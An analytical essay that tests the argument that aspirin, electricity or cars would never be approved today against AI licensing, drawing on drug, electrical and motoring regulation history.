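# "Aspirin or electricity would never be approved today" as an argument against AI licensing

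## The argument and where it came from

Opponents of AI licensing often argue that today's cautious regulators would have refused permission for fire, aspirin, electricity or the car, so a rule that gives regulators similar power over AI must be a bad one. AI licensing would require developers to get government permission to train or release certain AI models, usually frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The argument is a reductio ad absurdum (reductio for short), which rejects a rule by showing that it leads to a conclusion almost nobody accepts, in this case that the world would be better off without things like electric light.

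Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. A cautious rule of the modern kind would have blocked a technology that people now value.
2. Blocking that technology would have been a grave mistake.
3. AI licensing is the same kind of rule.
4. So governments should reject AI licensing.

Steps 1 and 2 are largely claims of fact. Checking step 1 requires knowing what the rule demands and what evidence the inventors had or could have gathered. Checking step 2 requires knowing how much good the technology did, how much harm came with it, and what people would have used instead. Step 3 is an analogy. Facts about aspirin can't settle it, because it depends on what an AI license would require and on whether the dangers of AI resemble those of a pill or a power line.

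Step 4 also rests on an unstated assumption about the balance between two kinds of error. A regulator can make a wrongful refusal, which keeps out a product that would have done net good, or a wrongful approval, which lets in one that does net harm. The argument counts only the refusals. A rule that would have kept aspirin off the shelves might also have kept off something much worse, and the case against the rule depends on which effect is larger. The philosopher Max More (2010), who has written at length against precaution, replies that officials do not weigh the two errors evenly. He argues that the press and Congress blame officials when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug that injures people, but few people ever learn what they lost when it holds back a drug that would have saved lives. If he is right, regulators lean toward refusal whatever the law requires, and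 aspirin would be one case among many.

### Two readings of "today"

"Aspirin would never be approved today" can mean two things, and the argument fares differently under each.

The claim can mean that a technology, as it stood when it was invented, would fail today's rules. If the FDA were given the pills and paperwork from 1899, when Bayer brought aspirin to market, it would reject them. It would also reject almost any other medicine of that year, because nobody then ran the trials the FDA now requires. Little follows from that, since a company that faced the rule would have had a reason to run the trials. The more interesting question is whether Bayer could have met today's rules, at a bearable cost and within a few years, if they had been in force in 1899.

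Some technologies may be impossible to prove safe in advance, because the evidence of safety comes only from use. Sir Colin Berry, a British pathologist, made this case to O'Neill (2004), in *More sorry than safe*, with blood transfusion as his example. Doctors began giving transfusions when they knew only some of the blood groups, and they discovered the others when patients reacted badly. The example is a strong objection to a rule that demands full knowledge in advance, but a much weaker one to a rule that allows supervised trials, where doctors could have seen the same reactions in fewer patients.

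The sentence can also mean that aspirin would not be approved if a chemist first discovered it now, when ibuprofen and acetaminophen already exist. KevinMD's *Aspirin would have a hard time getting approved by the FDA today* (2005) relayed such a claim, that aspirin discovered that year "would have died in the lab." A regulator might well hesitate to approve a new painkiller that causes stomach bleeding when other pills treat the same headache. Refusal would also harm patients less in that case, though they would still lose aspirin's effect on clotting, which helps to prevent heart attacks and which many newer painkillers lack.

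The argument needs steps 1 and 2 to be true under the same reading of the claim, which is harder than it looks. If the claim means that Bayer faces today's rules in 1899, the loss from a refusal would be enormous, but refusal is far from certain. If it means that a chemist discovers aspirin this year, refusal is more plausible, but the loss would be smaller.

### Premarket approval and the precautionary principle

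Critics of AI licensing compare it to two sorts of rule, and they often run the two together.

Premarket approval bars a company from selling a product until a regulator has reviewed evidence about it and agreed. The FDA's handling of new drugs is the standard example. *An FDA for AI?*, by Carpenter and Ezell, describes its two components as a minimum of experiments and a government license that depends at least partly on them. Both sides of the AI debate have drawn the comparison with AI. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who oppose licensing, describe the idea as an "FDA for algorithms" with a "pre-market approval regime for new AI applications," in a passage that appears in the AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA*. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made a similar comparison when he argued for regulation before Canadian members of parliament. He said that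 companies in many sectors, from drugs to bridges and trains, have to demonstrate that their products will not cause harm, and that computing has so far escaped this duty, according to the record on openparliament.ca.

The other is the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting on possible harm before anyone has proved it. According to More, it started as the German *Vorsorgeprinzip* and spread through the North Sea conferences, which began in 1984, into international environmental agreements.

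The weak form of the principle holds only that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. The usual example is the Rio Declaration, from the 1992 Earth Summit. The philosopher Marko Ahteensuu quotes its rule that, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason for "postponing cost-effective measures." The strong form puts the burden of proving safety on the innovator. Under the Wingspread Statement, from a 1998 meeting of scientists and environmental advocates in Wisconsin, the proponent of an activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof." In *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), his proposed replacement for the precautionary principle, More quotes that line. He also notes that Rio applies only to serious or irreversible damage and calls for cost-effective measures, while Wingspread has neither limit.

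Critics have often used a harsher wording than either. In 1999 the bioethicists Søren Holm and John Harris described a principle under which people must take measures that "prevent the possibility of harm" even when the causal link is weak and the harm unlikely. Guldberg (2004), in *Taking the debate to Europe*, reports that Berry called this the principle's central tenet, but Holm and Harris wrote it as part of a critique. Such a rule would stop nearly everything, because nearly everything might hurt someone. According to More, it would also forbid itself, since restrictions can do harm too.

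The reductio is a strong objection to the strong form but barely affects the weak form, which Regulation's *Paralyzing Principle* (2002), itself a critical article, describes as something "to which no reasonable person could object." Premarket approval of drugs falls between the two. The company must supply the evidence, as under the strong form, but the FDA asks whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and it routinely approves drugs with serious side effects. An argument that defeats the Wingspread wording therefore does not defeat FDA drug approval, and it may not defeat AI licensing either.

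### From a chemists' saying to a case about AI

The saying about aspirin is older than the debate over AI licensing, and its author is unknown. Angelo DePalma wrote in a 1998 trade editorial, Pharmaceutical Online's *'New, Improved' Aspirin?*, that every pharmaceutical chemist had heard the "apocryphal" statement that aspirin, discovered today, "would not get through FDA regs." DePalma was defending aspirin against news reports of a safer replacement. Americans were then taking about 29 billion aspirins a year, and he thought the saying reflected worse on the approval process than on aspirin, given so much evidence that the drug was safe and effective. But much of that evidence had come from a century of use, which a newly discovered drug would not have.

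Opponents of precaution developed the wider argument about technology in general. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky supplied much of the theory in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that if people must know the outcome before they are allowed to act, they can never act, and existing hazards keep harming them in the meantime.

The list of inventions came later. Prospect's *Over-precautionary tales* (2002) reviewed a European Environment Agency volume of 14 case histories, including asbestos and mad cow disease. The reviewer accepted that governments had often ignored good warnings, but objected to the lesson that regulators should also guard against dangers nobody has reason to suspect. The reviewer argued that hardly any action would pass that standard, since almost every invention, from fire and the wheel to the car and the airplane, has had consequences nobody foresaw, many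 of them harmful. The next sentence mentions aspirin, but as an example of a benefit nobody foresaw.

By 2003 aspirin had become an example of what the precautionary principle would have prevented. Ahead of a conference at the Royal Institution in London, the British online magazine Spiked asked 40 scientists what the world would have lost under the principle. BikeBiz, a cycling trade outlet, reported answers including vaccines, X-rays, the plough, the bicycle and the European discovery of America. Ilya Eigenbrot of Imperial College London named practically all drugs, "from aspirin to zovirax." That July, Manufacturing Chemist's *hard to swallow* (2003) repeated the aspirin example for readers in the drug industry.

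The survey is weak evidence for step 1. It collected opinions, and it tested an extreme version of the principle, in which, according to BikeBiz, experiments should go ahead only with a guarantee of no harm. The published answers are mostly lists, with no explanation of which regulator would have stopped aspirin or at what stage.

The science writer Colin Tudge, in *Assessing the Risk*, replied that the scientists had missed the point. He wrote that versions of the principle generally weigh drawbacks against benefits, and that every technology on the list would have passed because each promised so much. When penicillin appeared, diphtheria and septicemia were killing many people, and the risks were plainly worth taking. His reply is persuasive for penicillin but less so for quantum mechanics, also on the list, because nobody could have estimated the value of its uses in advance. The Wingspread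 wording also doesn't call for weighing drawbacks against benefits.

Another reply draws on the record of precaution. The European Environment Agency's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* reports that false alarms are scarce and that many cases called false alarms were mislabeled. But a search for false alarms can only cover hazards that someone raised and someone later studied. It would miss inventions that a strict rule discouraged at the start, which are the losses that worry critics most.

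More carried the argument from medicine to electricity and then to AI. In *The Proactionary Principle* he wrote that a widely applied precautionary principle would have meant no electricity generation or transmission. Five years later he published a longer list of examples, most of which he said the principle itself would have blocked. He was more careful about aspirin, writing that existing regulation, which he thought "falls well short of the precautionary principle," might deny it approval. In the same series he named "machine intelligence" among the future technologies that the principle would hold back.

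The best-known recent version is in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and now invests in technology companies, including AI companies. He calls the precautionary principle an enemy that "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire." He also writes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, but he does not explicitly connect the two claims.

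Andreessen made the connection himself in a podcast interview the same year, Huberman Lab's *Marc Andreessen*. He defined the principle as a demand that inventors prove a technology will have no negative effects before they release it, and cited nuclear power as the case where it had done harm. He then said people in Washington wanted AI developers to "prove that this can never get used for bad things." This is the strong form of the principle, and no developer could meet it. There was some basis for the comparison with nuclear power. At a Senate hearing that May, OpenAI's Sam Altman had called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission "a great analogy" for a new AI agency, as Reason reported. Andreessen did accept some constraints. When his host summed up his view as going all in on AI and adding limits as people discover the need for them, he agreed and said nuclear power should have been treated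 the same way.

Others have since used the argument against particular proposals, with different examples. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* uses fire and the wheel against a Hawaii bill that invoked the precautionary principle and called for "affirmative proof of safety" from developers. For that bill, at least, the strong form of the argument is not a caricature. The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) imagines a Department of Electricity in 1900 struggling to write one code for houses, telephones and toasters. When Kevin Hassett, director of the US National Economic Council, suggested that advanced models might have to be "proven safe" like drugs before release, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* responded with the example of beta blockers, heart drugs that reached American patients years after European ones.

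Aspirin is missing from all of these. McCaughan (2024) pairs aspirin and AI in the headline *The Aspirin Test For AI?*, in the Pink Sheet, a trade publication on drug regulation, but no prominent opponent of AI licensing seems to have used aspirin as the main argument. The closest is More, who was arguing against the precautionary principle years before anyone in Congress proposed an AI license. The aspirin version is best understood as a combination of an old saying about drugs and a newer argument about AI.

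The link matters for step 3 because aspirin belongs to the field where premarket approval has the most public support. In a reply to Andreessen's manifesto, the economist John Quiggin (2023) wrote that people widely support precaution for new medicines, while few would want it for new restaurant menus. Most people want the FDA to keep vetting drugs, and someone can want this while accepting that it might reject aspirin today.

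## Aspirin: how it was regulated and whether it would pass now

Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, seven years before the United States had a general federal drug law. The 1906 law banned adulterated and mislabeled drugs but did not require approval, according to the FDA's guide *Marketed Unapproved Drugs* (2011). Premarket approval came in 1938, after a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an early antibiotic, killed more than 100 people. The manufacturer had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The FDA's *Termination of the Food and Drug Administration's Unapproved Drugs Initiative* (2021) notes that an animal study or a search of the scientific journals would have revealed the danger. The 1938 rules required companies to show that a new drug was safe, and from 1962 they also had to show that it worked.

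### Was aspirin grandfathered?

Both laws exempted some older drugs, a practice known as grandfathering. The 1938 clause covers a drug that was already on the market if its label still makes the same claims about how to use it. The 1962 clause exempts a drug from proof of effectiveness if its composition and label have not changed since that year and it met certain other conditions. This is why many people believe that aspirin is legal only because it is old. The Washington Times (2005) pointed out that aspirin existed before the FDA.

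The clauses protect much less than this suggests. Courts have read them very narrowly, and a company that claims the exemption has to prove that it qualifies. In *United States v. Generix Drug Corp.* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a "drug" in this part of the law means the whole product, not just its active ingredient. The FDA therefore holds that a product loses its 1938 exemption if it differs in any respect from the version sold before then. The agency is this strict for safety reasons. Companies had sold injectable vitamin E for premature infants since at least 1949, but a new high-strength formulation killed 38 infants in 1983.

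Few modern aspirin tablets could meet that test, but they don't have to. In 1972 the FDA began to review non-prescription drugs by class, with a panel of outside experts for each. Each review led to an OTC monograph, a rule that lists the permitted ingredients, doses and labels for that class. Companies may sell a non-prescription drug that follows the monograph without separate approval.

Time's *Relieving the Analgesic Headache* describes the painkiller panel's 1,200-page study, reported in 1977, in which the six members confirmed that aspirin relieves minor aches and reduces fever. They also wanted companies to drop vague claims, such as relief of "jumpy nerves," and to warn people with ulcers and women in late pregnancy. The FDA proposed a monograph in *Internal Analgesic, Antipyretic, and Antirheumatic Drug Products for Over-the-Counter Human Use* (1988). It turned down a request to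 make aspirin prescription-only, citing the panel's finding that the drug was safe and effective.

The proposal then remained unfinished for three decades, while aspirin stayed on sale. Congress ended the delay with the pandemic relief act of March 2020. The FDA's *Over-the-Counter (OTC) Monograph M013* (2022) now lists aspirin as a permitted ingredient and requires a stomach-bleeding warning on the package.

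The claim that aspirin "was simply grandfathered" is legally wrong, though it is fair as a description of aspirin's history. No regulator judged aspirin before it went on sale, and no federal panel reviewed it for more than 70 years. But experts did eventually examine the evidence, and a drug could lose its approval however old it was. Phenacetin, a painkiller even older than aspirin, lost its approval in 1983 because it damaged the kidneys.

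The review still doesn't show how a new drug would fare, because an ingredient normally needed a long record of use to qualify. In 1984 the FDA refused to add ibuprofen to the painkiller monograph, partly because it hadn't been used widely enough for long enough. Companies had to get ordinary drug approvals to sell ibuprofen instead, and a newly discovered aspirin would need one too.

Some newer aspirin products have gone through FDA applications. In January 2013 the agency approved PL 2200, an aspirin capsule later sold as Vazalore. The Honest Apothecary's *Aspirin Meets Cool New Science* (2013) quotes the developer's report that 71 percent fewer trial patients developed ulcers on the capsule than on ordinary aspirin. But unlike the developer of a new molecule, this one could rely on a century of evidence about aspirin and only had to show that its capsule compared well with a drug already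 on the market.

### The case that it would fail

The drug-discovery chemist Derek Lowe, who said aspirin "would have died in the lab," made the best-known version of this case in 2005, the year after Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx for causing heart attacks. According to the extract in the blog post *Aspirin as Vioxx?*, aspirin roughly doubles the risk of a severe stomach or bowel event, usually bleeding that puts the patient in hospital. Coatings and lower doses help only a little. Aspirin also causes stomach lesions in rats and dogs, the standard animals for toxicity tests, at doses that would worry any company developing a new compound.

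Aspirin's benefits and harms are hard to separate because the cyclooxygenase enzymes it blocks contribute to pain and inflammation but also help protect the stomach lining and form blood clots. Lowe thought a modern company would look for a compound that blocked only some of these enzymes, and would end up with drugs like Vioxx and Celebrex.

His claim is about companies, though, not the FDA. "No modern drug development organization would touch it," he wrote, and in another passage, reproduced in Coyote Blog's *Jury Kills Vioxx. Penicillin Next?* (2005), he said that some old drugs would never have reached the FDA. He also worried about lawsuits. By his figures, penicillin and related antibiotics kill about one patient in every 50,000 to 100,000 courses of treatment. Over 9 million prescriptions, the number doctors wrote for Vioxx, that would mean 90 to 180 deaths. He expected the resulting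 lawsuits to ruin any company with such a drug, which looser approval rules would not prevent.

Companies' decisions to drop compounds aren't fully separate from regulation, since they drop some partly because they expect trouble at the FDA. But they also drop them because they have other candidates, and they did so long before anyone needed approval. If an account that the Bayer chemist Arthur Eichengrün published in 1949 is accurate, the greatest threat to aspirin came from its own manufacturer, which nearly abandoned it in the 1890s. In his version, which Harrison recounts in *The Uncertain Origins of Aspirin*, Bayer's head of pharmacology, Heinrich Dreser, called aspirin a heart poison and blocked human trials. Eichengrün tried it on himself, then quietly gave it to doctors, whose good results led Bayer to reconsider.

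Others did predict that the FDA would refuse aspirin. Joshua Prager, a pain specialist at UCLA, told National Public Radio in 2005 that aspirin "probably would not get FDA approval." Reason's *Free Advice for the FDA* quoted him alongside estimates that bleeding from aspirin and similar painkillers kills between 3,500 and 16,500 people a year. These estimates are poor evidence that the FDA would refuse aspirin, because they include deaths from drugs that it had approved and left on the market.

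### The case that it would pass

*Aspirin Would Never Be Approved Today*, a 2010 post on the American College of Cardiology's website, argued that no new treatment will win approval if the aim is for no patient ever to suffer harm. That is true, but the FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks for a particular use. A company names the use it wants on the label, then supplies safety tests and well-controlled trials showing that the drug works for that use.

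A new drug also doesn't generally have to outperform the drugs already on sale. Some critics think the approval requirement is too weak. HealthDay's *FDA Taken to Task, Again* (2005) quoted Jerry Avorn, a Harvard physician, calling it "a minimal standard that would be unacceptable anywhere else in research."

Aspirin could meet the effectiveness standard for pain fairly easily, because trials in headache or dental pain are short and need few patients. The best guide to whether it would pass on safety is how the FDA has treated similar drugs. The agency approved ibuprofen in 1974, naproxen in 1976 and celecoxib (Celebrex) in 1998, and later allowed ibuprofen and naproxen to be sold without a prescription. All three can cause serious stomach bleeding, and ibuprofen and naproxen also injure the stomachs of laboratory animals.

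Merck's Arcoxia is a counterexample, because it shows that the FDA can refuse a new painkiller that has a serious risk and many existing rivals. Arcoxia was easier on the gut than older painkillers, and The New York Sun's *FDA Steps Backward* argued that its approval "should have been a slam dunk," since nearly every other advanced country had approved it. The FDA refused it in 2007, after its advisers had voted 20 to 1 against it, largely because of the risk to the heart.

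Aspirin had weaker competition in 1899 than it would have now. Its main rival was salicylic acid, which caused nausea, stomach irritation and ringing in the ears. Aspirin was gentler, so Bayer could probably have won approval under today's rules after a few years of trials. If aspirin were discovered now, its approval for ordinary pain would be much less certain.

### One drug, two verdicts

The FDA has judged aspirin by modern standards, for uses nobody had in mind in 1899. The FDA's *Internal Analgesic, Antipyretic, and Antirheumatic Drug Products for Over-The-Counter Human Use* (1998) considered whether labels for doctors should recommend aspirin to prevent a first heart attack. The main evidence was a large trial in American physicians, whose preliminary report showed 47 percent fewer heart attacks among those taking aspirin. But cardiovascular deaths were almost equal, at 81 with aspirin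 and 83 without, and there were 23 strokes from bleeding in the brain with aspirin and 12 without. A British trial in 5,139 doctors had found no protection against a first heart attack.

The FDA refused the claim but accepted aspirin for people who had already had a heart attack or ministroke, because the drug had a proven net benefit for them. It wrote that aspirin's side effects "would not prevent the use of aspirin" if the benefits outweighed the risks overall.

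*Aspirin in the primary and secondary prevention of vascular disease* (Antithrombotic Trialists' Collaboration, 2009) later measured the difference. It pooled six trials in 95,000 people without earlier heart disease or stroke, including the two trials in doctors, and 16 trials in 17,000 people who had already had a heart attack, stroke or ministroke. The table converts the paper's yearly rates into events per 1,000 people. A "serious vascular event" is a heart attack, a stroke or a death from a vascular cause, so it already includes strokes caused by bleeding.

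| Per 1,000 people in a year | Without aspirin | With aspirin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier disease: serious vascular events | 5.7 | 5.1 | 0.6 fewer |
| No earlier disease: major bleeds outside the brain | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 more |
| Earlier disease: serious vascular events | 82 | 67 | 15 fewer |

Among people without earlier disease, aspirin prevents about one serious event a year for every 1,700 who take it and causes about one major bleed for every 3,300. Whether that is worth it depends on how bad one thinks a bleed is compared with a heart attack. Among people with earlier disease, aspirin prevents about one serious event a year for every 67 who take it. The trials in this group recorded bleeding less completely, but even if aspirin caused ten times as many extra bleeds in them as in healthy people, there would still be only 3 more bleeds against 15 fewer serious events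 per 1,000 people a year.

A new drug with this second record would have a strong case for approval. In 1997 the FDA approved clopidogrel, another drug that prevents clots, based on a trial in which it prevented about 5 more events per 1,000 patients a year than aspirin did.

Medical advice now follows the same division. *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (US Preventive Services Task Force, 2022) recommends against starting daily aspirin at 60 or older to prevent a first heart attack or stroke. It leaves the decision to the individual for people aged 40 to 59 at raised risk. Doctors still routinely recommend aspirin after a heart attack. Current advice therefore largely supports the FDA's caution in 1998 about aspirin for healthy people.

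### Reye's syndrome

Regulators were also too slow to restrict aspirin in one case. Reye's syndrome is a rare and often fatal illness that causes brain swelling and liver damage, mostly in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Around 1980, studies in several US states found that children with the syndrome were more likely to have taken aspirin than other children with similar infections.

The FDA first gave notice of a possible warning label about Reye's syndrome in December 1982 but did not require one until March 1986, according to its *Rulemaking History for OTC Internal Analgesic Drug Products*. Aspirin companies argued that the studies were flawed, since parents of very sick children might remember medicines better or might have given more of them. Public Citizen, a consumer group, published a reply that addressed these biases and granted that nobody knew how aspirin contributed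 to the illness, but argued that regulators didn't need to know this to act. A government study then compared 30 children who had the syndrome with 145 who didn't. *Public Health Service Study on Reye's Syndrome and Medications* (Hurwitz and colleagues, 1985) reported that 93 percent of the first group had taken aspirin-type drugs, against 46 percent of the second.

Roughly 150 people with reported cases of Reye's syndrome died during the delay. Doctors reported about 500 cases between 1983 and 1985, and *Reye's Syndrome in the United States from 1981 through 1997* (Belay et al., 1999) found that 31 percent of reported cases were fatal. A label would not have prevented all of these deaths, but many other cases probably went unreported. Publicity had already helped before the label appeared, as reported cases fell from 555 in 1980 to about 200 in 1984. From 1987, there were 36 or fewer a year.

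The weak form of the precautionary principle fits this episode closely, because the evidence was incomplete, the harm was irreversible, and printing a warning cost little.

### What delay costs

Critics of the FDA make a stronger argument than the saying about aspirin when they complain that approval takes so long that patients die waiting. Aspirin is a small example. In 1988 a large international trial, ISIS-2, found that a month of aspirin, begun during a heart attack, prevented about 25 deaths per 1,000 patients within five weeks. The FDA did not propose adding this use to the label for doctors until 1996, and made the change final in 1998. Doctors could use aspirin this way in the meantime, and many did, so the number of lives lost to the delay is hard to estimate.

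In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the overall cost of the 1962 law. The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 afterward. He found little sign that the missing drugs were mostly useless, and concluded that the law hurt patients about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug spending.

One reply is that innovation slowed elsewhere too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, found that the number of new drugs per research dollar fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, which had no comparable effectiveness rule. The difference still suggests that American regulation had a substantial effect. Another reply is that Peltzman measured the effect of the 1962 law, which added a requirement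 to prove effectiveness. The FDA had already used the 1938 safety law to keep thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, off the American market. His result is therefore evidence against the effectiveness requirement, but provides little evidence about safety review.

Beta blockers are the standard example of deaths caused by slow drug approval. In the 1970s the clinical pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that one of them, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year by preventing further heart attacks. The FDA did not approve a beta blocker for that purpose until 1981, when it approved timolol. But practolol turned out to damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain in 1975. The FDA's slowness in approving a valuable class of drugs therefore also protected Americans from one of the most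 harmful drugs in that class.

*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) compares the harm of approving a useless drug with the harm of refusing an effective one, using data on how much death and disability each disease causes rather than relying on single cases. It then calculates how much risk of approving a useless drug the FDA should accept. The usual limit is 2.5 percent. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the best limit is between 23.9 and 27.8 percent by this calculation, which means the FDA is far too strict. For prostate cancer it is between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, which means the FDA is somewhat too lax.

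The exact figures depend on debatable assumptions, including a 50% chance before the trial that the drug works. Many experimental drugs have a lower chance, which would call for a stricter limit. A looser limit could also weaken the incentive to run good trials, because companies would have less to prove. Still, it is hard to dispute that a regulator should accept more risk when a disease is deadlier and the existing treatments are worse. That reasoning supports a looser limit for a pancreatic cancer drug much more than for a new headache pill.

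## Electricity, cars and nuclear power: what regulators did

Electricity never faced anything like FDA approval. When companies began selling it around 1880, no agency asked them to prove it was safe. They did need permission to run wires through the streets, and governments and insurers added rules over the next 30 years as they learned how electricity killed people and started fires.

### Electricity

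The Brush Electric company began lighting several New York avenues with arc lamps in 1880. These lamps make a harsh, bright light by passing current between two carbon rods. Thomas Edison opened a power station for indoor bulbs in 1882. According to CUNY, the city's public university, Brush, Edison and two other companies held franchises to compete in most of Manhattan, and the streets had more than 1,500 arc lights by 1886. A franchise gave a company the right to use the streets but did not cover safety.

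Edison buried his cables, but his rivals hung theirs from poles because it was much cheaper, and the wires regularly snapped and fell into the street. From 1884 New York City tried to make the companies bury them, but businesses kept blocking it with court injunctions. In October 1889, a live wire killed a telegraph worker in front of thousands of people. Mayor Hugh Grant said he "would not care if all the electric lights in the city stopped" if that would prevent another death, according to the NYC Municipal Archives' *The Electric Grid*. He soon had the current to the arc lights cut off. The courts refused further injunctions, and all the poles came down over the next few years, CUNY reports.

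Few regulators have treated a new technology as harshly as the city treated electricity, yet electricity kept spreading. Demand grew so fast that the city issued temporary permits to keep up. Burying the wires cost the companies money, but Edison had already shown that it was possible.

Much of the early safety regulation came from insurers, who had to pay for the fires. The National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code*, first issued in 1897, set rules for wiring and equipment, and cities later wrote it into law. It combined five existing American codes and borrowed from German and English rules, according to Electrical Contractor's *125 and Counting*. Product testing began in a similar way. William Merrill, a young engineer, inspected electrical installations at the 1893 Chicago world's fair, which ran without a major electrical fire, according to UL Research Institutes'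 *Our History*. The next year, with $350 of equipment, he opened the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, according to Brady's *129 Years*.

New York and Wisconsin gave state utility commissions power over electric companies in 1907, and most states followed within about a decade. The commissions mainly controlled prices and decided which company could serve an area. About a third of American homes had electricity by 1920 and about two-thirds by 1930. Most farms still had none, mainly because long lines to scattered customers cost too much.

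Britain offers better evidence that regulation can slow the adoption of electricity. Its Electric Lighting Act of 1882 let a local authority buy out a private supplier after 21 years for only the second-hand value of its equipment. Local authorities could also reject private suppliers without supplying electricity themselves. In 1888 Parliament extended the period before a buyout to 42 years, and many new companies soon sold shares. *The False Start* (Kennedy and Delargy, 2025) says the act shows "the hazards of regulating an emerging technology before it was well understood."

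Even so, they blame the delay mainly on a financial scandal. In 1882 Britain's leading electrical company, Anglo-American Brush, paid out its cash as a special dividend, then demanded more money from its shareholders a few months later. Its share price collapsed, and investors lost trust in the industry. Companies could also avoid the act by running wires over rooftops. The 17 suppliers that local authorities eventually bought had earned their investors an average of 11.1 percent a year, which suggests that the fear of a cheap buyout was mistaken, although the evidence is limited because at least 12 of the 17 started after Parliament had softened the law. The act is also a poor example of precaution because Parliament wrote it to prevent monopoly, not accidents.

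Today a new power line needs government approval, new wiring usually needs a permit and an inspection, and most American appliances carry a testing laboratory's mark. The overhead wires of 1889 would fail these rules. Edison's buried cables would need better insulation and fittings, but nothing suggests he could not have supplied them. More's claim that precaution would have prevented electricity holds only for a rule that demands proof of no harm at all.

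### The red flag law

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is the best example of caution that held a technology back. It limited self-propelled road vehicles to 4 miles an hour in the country and 2 in towns. Each vehicle needed a crew of three, one of whom had to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag, according to Mental Floss' *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore*. Parliament was mostly concerned with heavy steam engines that frightened horses. Kyprianou attributes the law to lobbying by the stagecoach and locomotive industries, which feared competition from the car, but Karl Benz did not build his first car until 20 years later.

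By 1878 the law no longer required a red flag, as Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014) points out, but it still required someone to walk ahead of the vehicle. In January 1896 a village constable in Kent saw a Benz pass his cottage at about 8 miles an hour, chased it and caught up half an hour later. A court fined the owner. That August, the UK Parliament's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* exempted light vehicles from the old rules, and from November they could travel at up to 14 miles an hour.

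Historians disagree about how much harm the law did. The economic historian James Foreman-Peck, in *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car*, argues that it greatly reduced the incentive to invent in Britain, because few people will develop a product for a market that the law has almost closed. By the time the market opened, foreign companies had a lead. *The growth of motor traffic*, part of the British government's Buchanan Report (1963), says the law kept cars from taking root "for a few years." Other historians think the law hardly mattered and blame British engineers' attachment to steam and traditional methods.

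Britain seems to have recovered quickly. According to the figures Foreman-Peck uses, 334 car makers entered the business there between 1895 and 1904, compared with 322 in France, although the French industry had a head start and supplied much of the British market.

Other countries also limited the damage from the British law. Foreman-Peck (2019), in *An American and European Technological Difference*, describes how the center of innovation moved to France, which had good roads and allowed road testing. Germany restricted cars too, and Berlin had only 24 registered private motor vehicles in 1900. If France had copied the British law, the loss would have been much larger.

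The earlier loss of Britain's steam carriages may have been greater. They carried paying passengers in the 1830s, and most writers blame high road tolls for ending the business. But *Technological Failures in the History of Capitalism* questions whether the carriages were ever cheaper to run than stagecoaches.

The red flag law now appears in arguments about AI, including the economist Bronwyn Howell's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (AEI, 2024). Howell argues that regulators guarded against a danger they knew, runaway horses, even though a car was easier to control than a horse. She adds that precaution need not mean a ban. Her criticism is fair, but it applies best to the decade after 1886, when Parliament left cars under a rule written for traction engines, which were very different machines. A duty to review old rules would have solved much of that problem.

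### Permission to sell a car today

American cars need no premarket approval for safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) publishes standards for things like brakes and airbags, and each maker certifies that its own cars meet them, a system called self-certification. NHTSA tests some cars after they go on sale and can order recalls. Emissions are an exception, since a maker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency before it can sell a new model.

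The European Union requires type approval for cars, which means a national authority must approve each model before it can be sold. Many new models have reached the European market under this system. The tests are published, so engineers know what requirements a car must meet, and a manufacturer needs approval only once per model, however many cars it sells.

Driverless taxis are a harder test than conventional cars because they are less familiar. California requires permits for them from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lets companies progress from testing with a safety driver to testing without one and then to commercial use. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether they can charge passengers. In August 2023 the commission allowed two companies, Waymo and Cruise, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

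That October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying its cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

Waymo kept its permits, and by February 2026 it was providing about 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Its own researchers report that its cars have far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. But Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

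California's permits therefore let a new, risky kind of car reach the public, and let the state stop one company without stopping its competitor. But in February 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, withdrew a proposal to allow commercial driverless taxis outside New York City. If Waymo's safety figures hold up, her decision will lead to deaths that driverless taxis would have prevented.

### Nuclear power

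Nuclear power is the strongest example for opponents of licensing. Andreessen cited it, and Altman offered it as a model for AI. In the United States, a company needs a federal license to build a reactor and to run it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing in 1975. Between 1978 and 2012 it authorized no new power reactors for construction, though it let companies open dozens that they had already started building.

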